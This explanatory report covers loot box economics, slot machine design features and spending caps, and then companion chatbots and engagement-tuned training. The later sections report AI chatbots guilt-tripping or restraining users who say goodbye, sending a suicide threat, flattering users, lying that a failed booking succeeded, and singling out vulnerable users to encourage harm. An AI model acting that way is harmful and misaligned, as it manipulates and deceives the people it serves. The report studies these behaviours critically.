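The figure was 97% for heavy spenders and about 10% for other players. A third of the value to heavy spenders came from having just opened another box. In a simulation without this effect, revenue fell by 91%. The effect might be a growing urge to continue, but it could also appear because people who feel like opening boxes open several in a row.

"Direct value" isn't necessarily all the thrill of gambling, because it includes anything that better chances in the main stages can't explain, such as the pleasure of collecting. It may also include the characters' usefulness in special events, which the model leaves out even though people played events more often than main stages. Players who took part in more events did have a stronger taste for loot boxes. When Amano and Simonov allowed for more variety within the two groups, the direct share was about 93% for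 heavy spenders and 34% for the rest. The difference is still large, but Columbia Business School goes too far in its announcement of the study by saying that heavy spenders' primary motivation is to gamble.

Dependence on heavy spenders can also give a company a reason to make its product worse for everyone else. In another simulation, a 10% cut in the chance of winning each stage more than doubled revenue, because heavy spenders bought more boxes to keep progressing. Other players lost interest, and the number of stages played fell by 19%. The real company didn't make the game this hard, and Amano and Simonov suggest this was because it needed its non-paying players, who push a game up the app store rankings and tell their friends about it.

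### Bans and spending caps

Amano and Simonov also used their model to simulate restrictions. The caps in this table limit a player's lifetime spending, and the middle column shows the benefit heavy spenders get from opening boxes, minus what they pay.

| Rule | Heavy spenders' benefit from boxes | Company's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100% | 100% |
| $500 cap | 99.9% | 86.5% |
| $300 cap | 98.3% | 62.2% |
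| $100 cap | 84% | 24.3% |
| Free boxes only | about 50% | 0% |
| No boxes | 0% | 0% |

Banning boxes entirely also reduced the value ordinary players got from the game itself by 25%, because they relied on the characters. None of the caps affected ordinary players, since no simulated ordinary player spent as much as $100. So a $100 cap would have removed three-quarters of the company's revenue while affecting at most 1.5% of its players.

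Heavy spenders lose so little under the higher caps because, once they have spent $500, another box is worth only about its price to them. Nearly all the benefit of these later purchases goes to the company.

Fabliha Ibnat, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, asked in *Discussion* (2024) whether the pleasure of opening loot boxes should count as a benefit at all, since it may come partly from a lack of self-control. Amano and Simonov agree that their data can't separate genuine enjoyment from a lack of self-control. The answer hardly affects the case for a $500 cap, which takes away almost none of heavy spenders' enjoyment even if all of it is genuine. It matters much more for a $100 cap, which takes away 16% of that enjoyment, and for a ban.

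Evidence on harm is also inconclusive. In *Loot box spending is associated with problem gambling but not mental wellbeing*, gamers who bought loot boxes scored about twice as high on a problem gambling scale as those who didn't (2.20 against 1.07), but the two groups had similar mental wellbeing.

Ibnat also noted that the simulated players don't anticipate the cap. Real players who knew about it might ration their purchases, quit earlier or open a second account.

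Direct evidence from real restrictions is scarce. *Problem gamblers spend less money when loot boxes are removed* (Zendle, 2019) surveyed players of *Heroes of the Storm* before and after the game dropped loot boxes. Problem gamblers appeared to spend significantly less afterwards, but the study had only 112 players and its results were mixed.

*Differences in online gambling expenditure between players from Germany, Spain, Netherlands* (Auer and Griffiths, 2026) compared 926,086 online gamblers in six countries. The Netherlands generally limits deposits to €700 a month with each operator, and Germany to €1,000 a month across all licensed operators. The top 20% of players placed 79% of the money bet in the Netherlands and 86% in Germany, compared with 95% in the United States, where no state requires players to set limits. This pattern is consistent with caps making betting less concentrated,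 but Britain has no monthly maximum and its figure was 88%, close to Germany's. The countries also differ in the games they allow, and some Dutch and German gamblers may have moved to unlicensed sites that don't appear in the data.

Companies sometimes give up revenue from heavy spenders even when no law caps spending. Forrest and McHale report that Britain's largest online gambling operators appear to have done so after the year they studied. One told the regulator that it had cut the share of its income from "high spending customers" from 19% to 5% in three years, though it did not define the term. Operators' revenue fell by about 16% even as the number of active accounts rose. Between 2017 and March 2023, the regulator had fined gambling companies £188 million, mostly for failing to check on customers who were losing large amounts, and the government was considering stricter rules. Forrest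 and McHale think these pressures probably explain the change. If so, the operators accepted a large loss of revenue once the expected penalties rose.

### Which AI services resemble this

Flat subscriptions largely prevent this pattern. Everyone on ChatGPT Plus in the United States pays $20 a month however much they chat, so the most active 1% of these subscribers supply 1% of the group's subscription revenue. Expensive tiers allow some concentration. If 99 people subscribe to Plus and one subscribes to the $500 plan, that one person supplies a fifth of the group's revenue, but the price is fixed and the customer knows it in advance.

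Credits, virtual gifts and top-ups have no such ceiling unless the provider adds one. A companion app that sells gifts for a character, or an image generator that sells more pictures once the monthly allowance runs out, charges much as the puzzle game does, but its customers may behave differently. An illustrator might spend hundreds of dollars on image credits for paid work, which would be heavy spending but not harmful. Amano and Simonov's distinction between useful and thrilling purchases is hard to apply to a companion app, because there are no stages to win and enjoying the relationship is the purpose of the product.

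A puzzle game company pays almost nothing to supply a new character, but an AI provider pays to compute every message and picture that a heavy spender buys. The provider's profits may therefore depend less on heavy spenders than its revenue does. These costs matter little when heavy spenders buy virtual gifts, which are nearly free to supply, or text from a cheap model.

No AI company appears to have published how spending is distributed among its users, so outsiders can't tell whether companion apps or image generators depend on heavy spenders as gambling companies do. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* (2025) gives the widely repeated figure that the top 10% of AI companion apps earn 89% of the revenue in their category. This figure measures how revenue is concentrated among apps, and it would be the same if every user of the leading apps paid an identical fee.

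The same article cites estimates by the research firm Appfigures of 220 million downloads and $221 million in consumer spending by July 2025, or about a dollar per download. Many spending patterns could produce that average. If one download in a hundred led to $100 of spending and the rest to none, a lifetime cap of $100 per user would not reduce these apps' revenue. If one in a thousand led to $1,000 and the rest to none, the same cap would reduce it by 90%.

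## Design features that prolong use, from slot machines to companion chatbots

Most heavy gamblers lose their money over thousands of small bets, so a gambling company's income depends on keeping them playing. Slot machines do this especially well. They brought in about 63% of Nevada casinos' revenue, according to *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses* (Barton, Yazdani and colleagues, 2017), a review of 51 studies.

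Companion chatbots, like slot machines, keep people in long sessions. How far the comparison holds depends on how each slot machine feature works and whether it prolongs play.

### How slot machines keep people playing

The simplest feature is speed. A spin takes a few seconds and the next can start immediately, so small losses add up quickly. British operators kept 4.2% of stakes on slots and similar games. At that rate, someone betting £1 every ten seconds loses about £15 an hour on average, and someone betting £1 every 2.5 seconds loses about £60.

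The second feature is unpredictable reward. Each spin has the same chance of paying out, so wins arrive after a varying number of bets. Psychologists call this a random ratio schedule. If one spin in ten wins, a player has a 12% chance of going 20 spins without a win. A losing streak doesn't change the odds of the next spin, so there is never an obvious moment to stop.

Random rewards strongly affect the brain's dopamine system, but they may not be what turns gambling into a habit. In *Does the Habit Theory of Addictions Extend to Disordered Gambling?*, Van Timmeren and Clark (2026) point out that habits tend to form faster when outcomes are predictable. They suggest that gambling could still become a habit because, although wins are uncertain, nearly every bet brings excitement or an escape from distress. They consider the research on this inconclusive.

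A third feature, the loss disguised as a win, requires a machine that takes several bets at once. In an example from Barton and colleagues, a player bets 5 credits on each of 15 lines, 75 in total, and wins back 30. The player has lost 45 credits, but the machine plays the same kind of music and animation as it does for a real win.

A simulation of the slot machine game *Moneystorm* shows how much this can change the experience of playing. King-Parker and Sharman (2026), in *Investigating Outcome Types and Betting Strategies in Roulette*, describe the results of 5,000 spins on one line and 5,000 spins on 20 lines:

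| | One line | 20 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Spins that paid something | 15.4% | 47.9% |
| Credits bet | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| Credits paid out | 4,525 | 90,504 |
| Share of bets returned | 90.5% | 90.5% |

A slot machine player betting on 20 lines got a payout on almost every second spin but lost 9,496 credits, while a player betting on one line lost 475. Payouts smaller than the bet are losses disguised as wins. In the studies that Barton and colleagues reviewed, players who met more of these disguised losses generally overestimated how much they were winning. Problem gamblers also preferred games that had them.

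### Near misses and the 30% claim

A near miss is a loss that looks close to a win, such as two cherries and a lemon on a machine that pays for three cherries. Because each result is random, slot machine players cannot learn from a near miss the way a basketball player can learn from a shot that almost goes in. The psychologist B. F. Skinner suggested in 1953 that near misses encourage people to keep playing at no cost to the machine's owner. Manufacturers can also weight the reels so that jackpot symbols stop just above or below the winning line more often than they would by chance.

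In 10 of 11 studies covered by the review, near misses produced large skin conductance responses, a sign of arousal. Players often found near misses less pleasant than ordinary losses but still reported a stronger wish to keep playing.

The evidence that near misses make people keep playing is much weaker than the evidence that they make people want to. The best-known claim is that near misses prolong play most when they occur on about 30% of spins. It comes from an experiment by Kassinove and Schare, which *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019) examines in detail. Participants played 50 rounds for money on a simulated machine, with near misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins. The machine then stopped producing wins and near misses, and participants could keep playing for as long as they liked. From that point, the 30% group played an average of 10.26 spins,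 compared with 5.88 for the 15% group and 6.66 for the 45% group.

The claim rests on a difference of about four spins. Persistence also varied so much within the 30% group (standard deviation 11.47) that a few unusually persistent players could have raised its average. The last phase had no near misses, so it didn't test whether people keep playing while seeing them.

Attempts to repeat the result have mostly failed. Ghezzi and colleagues ran three experiments, and near-miss frequency affected persistence in only one, in which players persisted most at a rate of 66%. Players in a study by MacLin and colleagues persisted most at 45%, but the differences between rates were not statistically significant. *Autonomic responses during Gambling* nevertheless cites the MacLin study as support for the 30% figure.

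Another much-cited experiment, by Côté and colleagues, did find that people played longer when near misses continued. But in its first phase, every one of the nine wins came right after one of the 12 near misses, so a near miss meant a 75% chance of winning on the next spin. That gave people a good reason to keep playing, but real slot machines don't work that way. Pisklak and colleagues ran their own tests with pigeons and people and found no effect in either.

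The question isn't entirely settled. King-Parker and Sharman cite later work arguing that these tests left out features that may matter, such as spinning reels and multi-line displays, and studies in which people bet more after a near miss. Quaglieri, Pizzo and colleagues (2024), in *Gambling and virtual reality*, found this among students who reported more gambling problems, but tested only 36 people. Near misses probably change how players feel and may change the size of the next bet. There is little good evidence that they make people play longer, and none that 30% is a special number.

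### Rules that remove a feature

Governments have restricted some of these features without waiting for researchers to agree. Queensland, in Australia, banned designing near misses intentionally. Britain has required online slot spins to last at least 2.5 seconds since 2021, and in 2025 it limited stakes to £5 a spin, or £2 for adults under 25. King-Parker and Sharman credit controlled experiments with helping bring about stake limits and rules that make real wins sound different from disguised losses.

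Speed and stake limits cap how much a person can bet in an hour, even if the limits have no psychological effect. Under the British limits, someone who spins for an hour without a break can stake at most £7,200, or £2,880 if under 25. At the 4.2% rate used above, the average loss would be about £300 or £120, respectively.

It is harder to tell whether such rules also weaken the urge to play. In 2021, Britain slowed spins, banned automatic play and banned celebrations of disguised losses all at once, so even a large drop in playing time afterwards wouldn't show which of these features had been keeping people at the machine.

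### How companion chatbots reply to a goodbye

Someone who says goodbye to a chatbot clearly wants to stop. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) looked for deceptive design in how companion apps reply to goodbyes. They held 200 short conversations on each of six apps, ended each conversation with a message such as "I think I'll log off now", and classified the reply.

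The share of replies aimed at keeping the user on the app was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie (which belongs to the Chinese company MiniMax), 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on mental health, produced none. The widely quoted figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps, and including Flourish lowers it to 31%.

About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, which was the most common tactic. Other replies described the chatbot as hurt or abandoned, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. About 13% described physically holding the user back.

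To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people chat for 15 minutes with a companion they had built on OpenAI's GPT-4. Each participant then sent a goodbye and received either a polite farewell or one of five manipulative replies copied from the apps. Participants could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange from a fictional app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

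| Reply to the goodbye | Time spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| Hint at something the user will miss | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
| Physical restraint | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("I need you!") | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |

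All five replies kept people longer than the polite farewell did. De Freitas and colleagues say the replies increased use after the goodbye by up to 14 times. The multiple is so large because almost nobody sent anything after a polite farewell. The most effective reply added about three messages and 80 seconds.

The hint kept people chatting by making them curious. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. After all five replies, anger helped explain why people sent more messages and wrote more words, but not why they stayed longer, probably because many of them sent a quick protest and left. Among those who sent at least one more message after a manipulative reply, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% were polite about it. Guilt had no measurable effect, but people had talked to the chatbot for only 15 minutes, so they had little reason to feel guilty.

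The last column of the table shows which replies might drive users away. Restraint, neglect and demands for an answer all made people more inclined to give up the app. The other two replies made no significant difference, even though one of them was the most effective at keeping people in the conversation. De Freitas said in an interview for *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (Karpas, 2026) that people are bad at noticing this kind of manipulation. His own data support this only partly, because participants rated the hint as significantly more manipulative than a neutral reply. They may have noticed the manipulation and not minded it much.

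The chatbot service in the earlier example earns $10 from ads or credits per 1,000 messages and spends $2 on computing. If a million users say goodbye each month and the chatbot answers each with a hint of something more, these figures imply that the extra messages add about $27,000 to the service's profit. A flat-fee service would instead spend about $6,700 on the additional computing and earn nothing from it unless more people renewed. Replies that make customers cancel would also be a greater risk to the flat-fee service.

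The apps don't really test this reasoning. Replika and Character.AI both charge a subscription, yet more than a quarter of their replies were manipulative, so charging a subscription doesn't prevent the practice. Flourish has a different purpose from the other apps, which could explain its result just as well as its revenue model could, and six apps are too few to separate the two explanations.

The experiments also involved paid strangers in a single conversation, so they can't show whether manipulative replies bring people back the next day, or how those replies affect someone who has talked to the same companion for a year.

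### Sixteen relationships with chatbots

Long relationships are common on these apps. The Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) mentions an earlier study by De Freitas, which found that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had begun such relationships between 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chat histories. Some used companion apps, and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

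Many of the conversations had no natural end. The chatbots ended most turns with another question, even after users said they felt better. One woman had decided to delete her app after an exam, but her companion's farewell made her doubt the decision. Another participant told his companion he was tired of studying. It asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he then spent time reassuring it.

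Some messages were much worse. When one woman tried to end the relationship, the chatbot sent her a suicide threat. She told the researchers that this scared her even though she knew the character wasn't real. Other users described jealous accusations, or sexual messages that continued after they had objected.

One participant's account connects this behavior directly to revenue. Her app, BIMOBIMO, gave her a limited number of free messages a day. When she argued with her companion, it would "block" her, and she had to win it back. She used up her free messages quickly during these arguments and then had to pay for more. The company therefore had a financial incentive for the app to produce arguments, whether or not anyone there had planned them.

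Chen and Hiniker call such techniques relationship-based deceptive patterns, designs that serve the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026) classifies chatbot behavior using categories first developed for websites and apps.

Chen and Hiniker's study had sixteen participants, enough to show that something happens but not how often. They recruited through Reddit, RedNote and Discord, and approached some people because they had posted publicly about their relationships with chatbots, so the participants may be more attached than most users. Participants also chose which parts of their chats to share. Most apps were represented by only one to three people, too few to compare apps, and the study can't show whether the relationships left anyone better or worse off than they would otherwise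 have been. The account of arguments and paid messages comes from one person. Chen and Hiniker repeatedly write that companions are "designed" to hold on to users, but they studied what the chatbots wrote, not how the companies had built them.

### Random cards and affection levels

A companion app moves closer to gambling if it sells random rewards. Suppose an app charges $1 to draw a picture card of a character, and one draw in a hundred produces a rare card. A user needs 100 draws on average to get one, but 37% of users who buy 100 draws get no rare card, and 13% of those who buy 200 still have none. This is a loot box, and the evidence from the Japanese puzzle game applies to it fairly directly. But the prize here is a picture of someone the buyer may feel attached to, which could make it more tempting than a stronger character in a puzzle game.

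Affection levels resemble a loyalty card more than a slot machine if each message or gift adds points and a set total unlocks a new outfit or scene. The user then knows what the reward is and roughly what it will take to get it. This design can still encourage overspending if users can buy unlimited points, but the risk comes from the missing limit and users' attachment to the companion, not from chance.

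Sexual content is an obvious reward for an app to offer. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025), xAI's Grok app includes a companion that pushes flirtatious and explicit role-play, and the app's iPhone version was reportedly rated suitable for 12-year-olds when the companion appeared. But sexual content can also put customers off. One man in Chen and Hiniker's study chose the app Kindroid because it could make explicit images that Replika and Nomi would not. A woman who used another app complained that her companion turned every topic into sex.

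### How far the comparison with gambling holds

Chatbot users don't stake money on a reply in the hope of winning more, so conversation has no real equivalent of losses disguised as wins, where a slot machine celebrates a payout smaller than the bet. Spending limits modeled on gambling rules would make sense for apps that sell credits or random cards, but they wouldn't limit how long a subscriber paying $20 a month can talk.

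Companion chatbots, like slot machines, have no natural stopping points. A chatbot can always continue with another question, whereas a friend eventually gets tired or has to go to work. Knox and colleagues list the absence of natural endpoints as a potentially harmful trait of companions, although they present its effects as hypotheses. Chatbots only partly share the speed of slot machines, because people have to read and type.

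People are most likely to misapply the slot machine analogy when it comes to unpredictable reward. Participants in Chen and Hiniker's study mostly valued reliability in their companions. One woman turned to hers more often because she could count on it to take her side. Chatbot replies do vary, and one participant was touched when her companion suddenly brought up a detail she had mentioned long before. But if van Timmeren and Clark are right that predictable outcomes help habits form, a companion that is always available and always agrees might be habit-forming because it is predictable, the opposite of what the slot machine comparison suggests. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

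A chatbot reply that hints at something the user is about to miss is the closest match to a slot machine's near miss, since both suggest a reward just out of reach. The evidence is stronger for the chatbot version. De Freitas and colleagues found a large effect and replicated it with 1,160 new participants, whether people had chatted for five minutes or 15. But the same team ran both experiments, so independent researchers still need to repeat them.

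Unlike slot machines, companion chatbots can prolong use through attachment. People linger in conversations out of politeness or concern for the chatbot, even when they know it is software. Luria, who co-wrote the classification of chatbot design, told Karpas that very few users are confused about whether they are talking to software, and that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. If so, reminders that a companion is an AI would do little to help people leave.

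AI companions can also cause problems for people who aren't attached to them. In *Frictionless Love*, Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched 248,830 Reddit posts for descriptions of AI companions and signs of behavioral addiction. Disruption to daily life came up more often when people described their companion as a coach (25%) or a guardian than as a romantic partner. The researchers inferred these signs from what people chose to post, so the figures aren't rates of addiction. But they suggest that rules aimed only at romantic chatbots would miss some people who are struggling.

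### Intent or imitation

A reply that begs the user to stay may not reflect the company's intentions. Language models learn from human writing, which contains many clingy lovers and reluctant goodbyes, so a model playing a girlfriend can produce such lines without anyone having asked for them. The suicide threat, for example, came from a character that a user had created, based on a mentally ill character in a book.

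Readers are also quick to see a mind behind fluent text. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare this tendency to seeing faces in clouds. They distinguish it from human-like features that a company adds deliberately, such as a name, a voice or emotional language. A chatbot reply that begs the user to stay could involve both.

De Freitas and colleagues say they don't know whether the replies come from how the models were optimized, developers' instructions or a side effect of training. The large differences between apps show that manipulative goodbyes are avoidable, but not that anyone planned them. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers talked to popular characters that appeared on the screen, while on Replika they created new companions, so some of the difference may reflect which characters users like. Proving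 intent would require internal evidence, such as an instruction to delay departures, or a test in which a company saw that begging kept people online and chose that version for that reason.

A provider can still tolerate a harm it did not intend. De Freitas and colleagues published their results in August 2025, and since then the companies they named have had good reason to know what their apps were doing. Those companies also have an obvious safeguard, which is to make the chatbot say goodbye politely. The evidence of harm is weaker. A few unwanted messages are an annoyance, and no one has yet shown that users of apps with manipulative farewells sleep less, spend more or feel worse than they would with polite ones.

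## Training and tuning chatbots on engagement

A chatbot may beg users to stay because its developer trained it, or chose between versions of it, using data on how long people chat and whether they come back. Research papers, company statements and press reports show how this can happen, but are much less clear about whether developers do it for revenue.

### How a business metric enters a model

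In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers then train it on examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, one or more reward signals score them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Engagement can affect these scores, and later the choice of which model to release:

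1. The app records what users do after each reply, such as answering it, asking for a different one, clicking thumbs up or leaving.
2. Engineers turn these records into labels. A reply might get a 1 if the user kept chatting and a 0 if the user left.
3. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict the label from the conversation so far.
4. The reward model scores new replies. The company can use the scores to retrain the chatbot, or it can have the unchanged chatbot draft several replies and show only the one with the highest score.
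5. The company gives different versions of the chatbot to random groups of users, in what is known as an A/B test, and releases the version with the best results.

When a company combines several reward signals, their weights can determine which replies a chatbot learns to give. For example, if a user asks about a bad business idea, an honest reply might score 0.9 for accuracy and 0.5 for predicted user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher overall (0.82 to 0.66) if approval counts for 20% of the total, but the flattering reply scores higher (0.75 to 0.70) if approval counts for 50%. A company can therefore produce sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their welfare, without deliberately rewarding it.

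Training on engagement (steps 1 to 4) and selecting releases by engagement (step 5) can happen separately. A company that never trains on user behavior may still produce a more flattering chatbot if its candidate versions differ by chance and it keeps releasing the one people return to most. Selection is cruder than training because it picks among a few finished versions instead of shaping every reply. But someone has to look at the results and approve the release, so selection is better evidence than training of what a company was willing to accept.

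### Chai's experiments on its users

The clearest public example of engagement data shaping replies comes from the company behind the companion app Chai. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) described how they trained reward models on what Chai's users did after each reply. Without changing the chatbot itself, they had it draft four replies and showed users the one that the reward model scored highest. Drafting 16 replies lengthened conversations further but multiplied the computing required, so they kept to four.

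They then tested different reward models on groups of at least 10,000 new users for 30 days. This table shows changes relative to the same chatbot without a reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user keeps chatting | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

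If 100 of 1,000 new users would normally return on day 30, about 130 would return with the best version. In other tests, conversations grew by up to 70%.

Because Chai assigned users at random, the experiment shows that choosing replies this way caused people to use the app more. It also shows that long conversations and repeat visits are partly different goals. If returning users open the app equally often, the first reward model produces about 39% more messages on day 30 and the second about 29% more. Of these two, a provider paid by the message would prefer the first, and one that depends on renewals would prefer the second. Either provider would probably choose the combined model, which produces 52% more messages and has the most returning users. Each retention figure is uncertain by about 4.5 percentage points.

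Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether users were better off. Some of the gain probably came from better replies, since people ask for a different reply when the first one is bad. A reward model trained to avoid one- and two-star replies lengthened conversations by about 10%, while one trained to pick out top-rated replies had almost no effect. Chai published its use of engagement data, yet it did not perform worst in De Freitas and colleagues' later study of goodbyes. Its competitors may have used similar methods without publishing them.

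### Training that targets easily influenced users

Chai's method could only choose among replies that the chatbot already produced. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that went further, repeatedly retraining a chatbot on ratings from simulated users. The chatbot began as a small Meta model that already had safety training. Another model played the users and gave the equivalent of a thumbs up or thumbs down.

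Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. The chatbot encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the chatbot told users their booking had gone through, because users gave bad ratings to replies that mentioned an error.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of the users in the therapy-style conversations easy to influence. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified these users from background details in the conversation, even when those details did not describe them as gullible. In a service with a million users, 2% would be 20,000 people, yet average ratings could still be excellent. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language did not detect the change.

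The attempted fixes worked poorly. Mixing safety examples into the training data barely helped, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data often reduced the harm, but in the booking scenario the chatbot switched from lying about bookings to talking users out of making them.

These experiments show that training on ratings can teach a chatbot to identify and exploit a vulnerable minority of users if those users rate harmful replies highly. They don't show how many real users rate replies this way, because Williams and colleagues wrote the scenarios and simulated the ratings. The ratings also covered only one or two replies at a time. Training over longer conversations was unstable and did not produce more harm, so the study offers little evidence about training chatbots to keep users coming back over weeks.

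### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A real service had a milder version of this problem in April 2025. OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and began withdrawing it four days later because it was too sycophantic. The updated model validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on May 2.

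The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but according to OpenAI, together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is the same shift in weights as in the business idea example.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test liked it. But some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI's published principles discouraged sycophancy, but its release process did not include a test for it. The company weighed the testers' impressions against the positive results from users and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

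Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that the company had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful and tested those on users. Four employees said that users preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's own accounts don't mention daily return, but they list usage patterns among the things its A/B tests measure.

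Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report a more specific warning than OpenAI described. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user, and three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

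The release started on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company promised to add sycophancy tests and to block future releases over problems with a model's behavior even when A/B tests look good.

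How much the thumbs signal contributed is uncertain, because OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment. It is clearer that OpenAI chose the release based on user approval, since by its own account it gave users' favorable reactions more weight than its staff's doubts. But ChatGPT had no ads at the time, and each extra message cost the company money. OpenAI stood to gain growth, and later subscriptions from returning users. The episode is therefore evidence that a freemium service funded partly by investors can also reward flattery.

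The withdrawal didn't end the sycophancy. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the model too flattering and annoying, and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because an older version was worse at math, science and coding. It remained the default until August. OpenAI therefore knowingly left some sycophancy in place when it had a less sycophantic version available, though reportedly to preserve the model's abilities, not to increase engagement. It is unclear how harmful the company believed the remaining sycophancy was.

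### OpenAI's daily-use targets

Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the Times that OpenAI's decision to hire a firm to measure usage in early 2023 was controversial, because some colleagues didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product. By April 2025, the share of users who came back each day or week had become an important measure at the company.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, flattered users less, and some complained that it was cold. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying users. In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, his message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

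OpenAI describes its aim as "healthy engagement". Its spokeswoman, Hannah Wong, said that the company pays attention to whether users return because this shows that they find ChatGPT useful. OpenAI has also said that it does not aim to maximize the time people spend in ChatGPT. A target for daily users is consistent with that, because someone who asks one question counts the same as someone who chats for six hours. Reminding people to take a break during a long session would not hurt the target, but giving the chatbot a colder personality might, because fewer people might return.

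Wong has a point about usefulness. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a summary of OpenAI's research on how people use the chatbot, reports that practical guidance made up 28.8% of use outside work and seeking information 24.4%. Many people presumably return because the last answer helped. A company can't distinguish them from people who return for flattery by return rate alone, so it needs another way to check how its users are doing.

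The memo is also weak evidence about revenue models in particular. Turley justified the Code Orange by citing "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". A provider that charged everyone a flat fee would also worry about losing users to Google.

### Meta's chatbot rules

Engagement can also influence a chatbot through written rules, without any user data. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows* carried a Reuters report on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages, which set out what staff and contractors should accept when building and training the company's chatbots. Among other things, the document permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it.

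Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, and that Meta should never have allowed such conversations. He admitted that enforcement had been inconsistent. Meta later restricted teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity, and a spokeswoman conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

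In another Reuters article, carried by RNZ (2025), current and former employees who worked on Meta's chatbots said the rules reflected the company's emphasis on getting people to use the chatbots more. Two of them said that Zuckerberg scolded managers in 2024 for being too cautious about digital companions, and was unhappy that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this.

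If the employees are right, managers weakened a safeguard because it made the product less engaging, as the economic argument predicts for a company that earns money from attention. But the employees are anonymous, and the published excerpts don't include a reason for the rule about children.

The case also complicates the prediction that ad-funded providers suppress whatever offends advertisers. Few advertisers would want to be associated with a chatbot that flirts with children, yet Meta's secret rules allowed it until a news agency started asking questions. Advertisers can only object to what they know about, and they don't normally see private chats.

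### Do people return to a chatbot that flatters them?

Engagement metrics will reward sycophancy only if users prefer sycophantic chatbots. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this with three experiments on 2,405 people. In one experiment, 800 participants talked with a chatbot about a real conflict from their own lives, and the chatbot either took their side or disagreed with them.

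People who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated its answers higher and trusted it more. They also rated their likelihood of using it again 0.61 points higher on a seven-point scale, an increase of 13%. But they became more convinced that they were right and about 10% less willing to make amends.

Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy drives engagement, but they measured whether people intended to return and did not track whether they did. They also compared sycophancy only with disagreement, so some of the difference may come from people disliking criticism.

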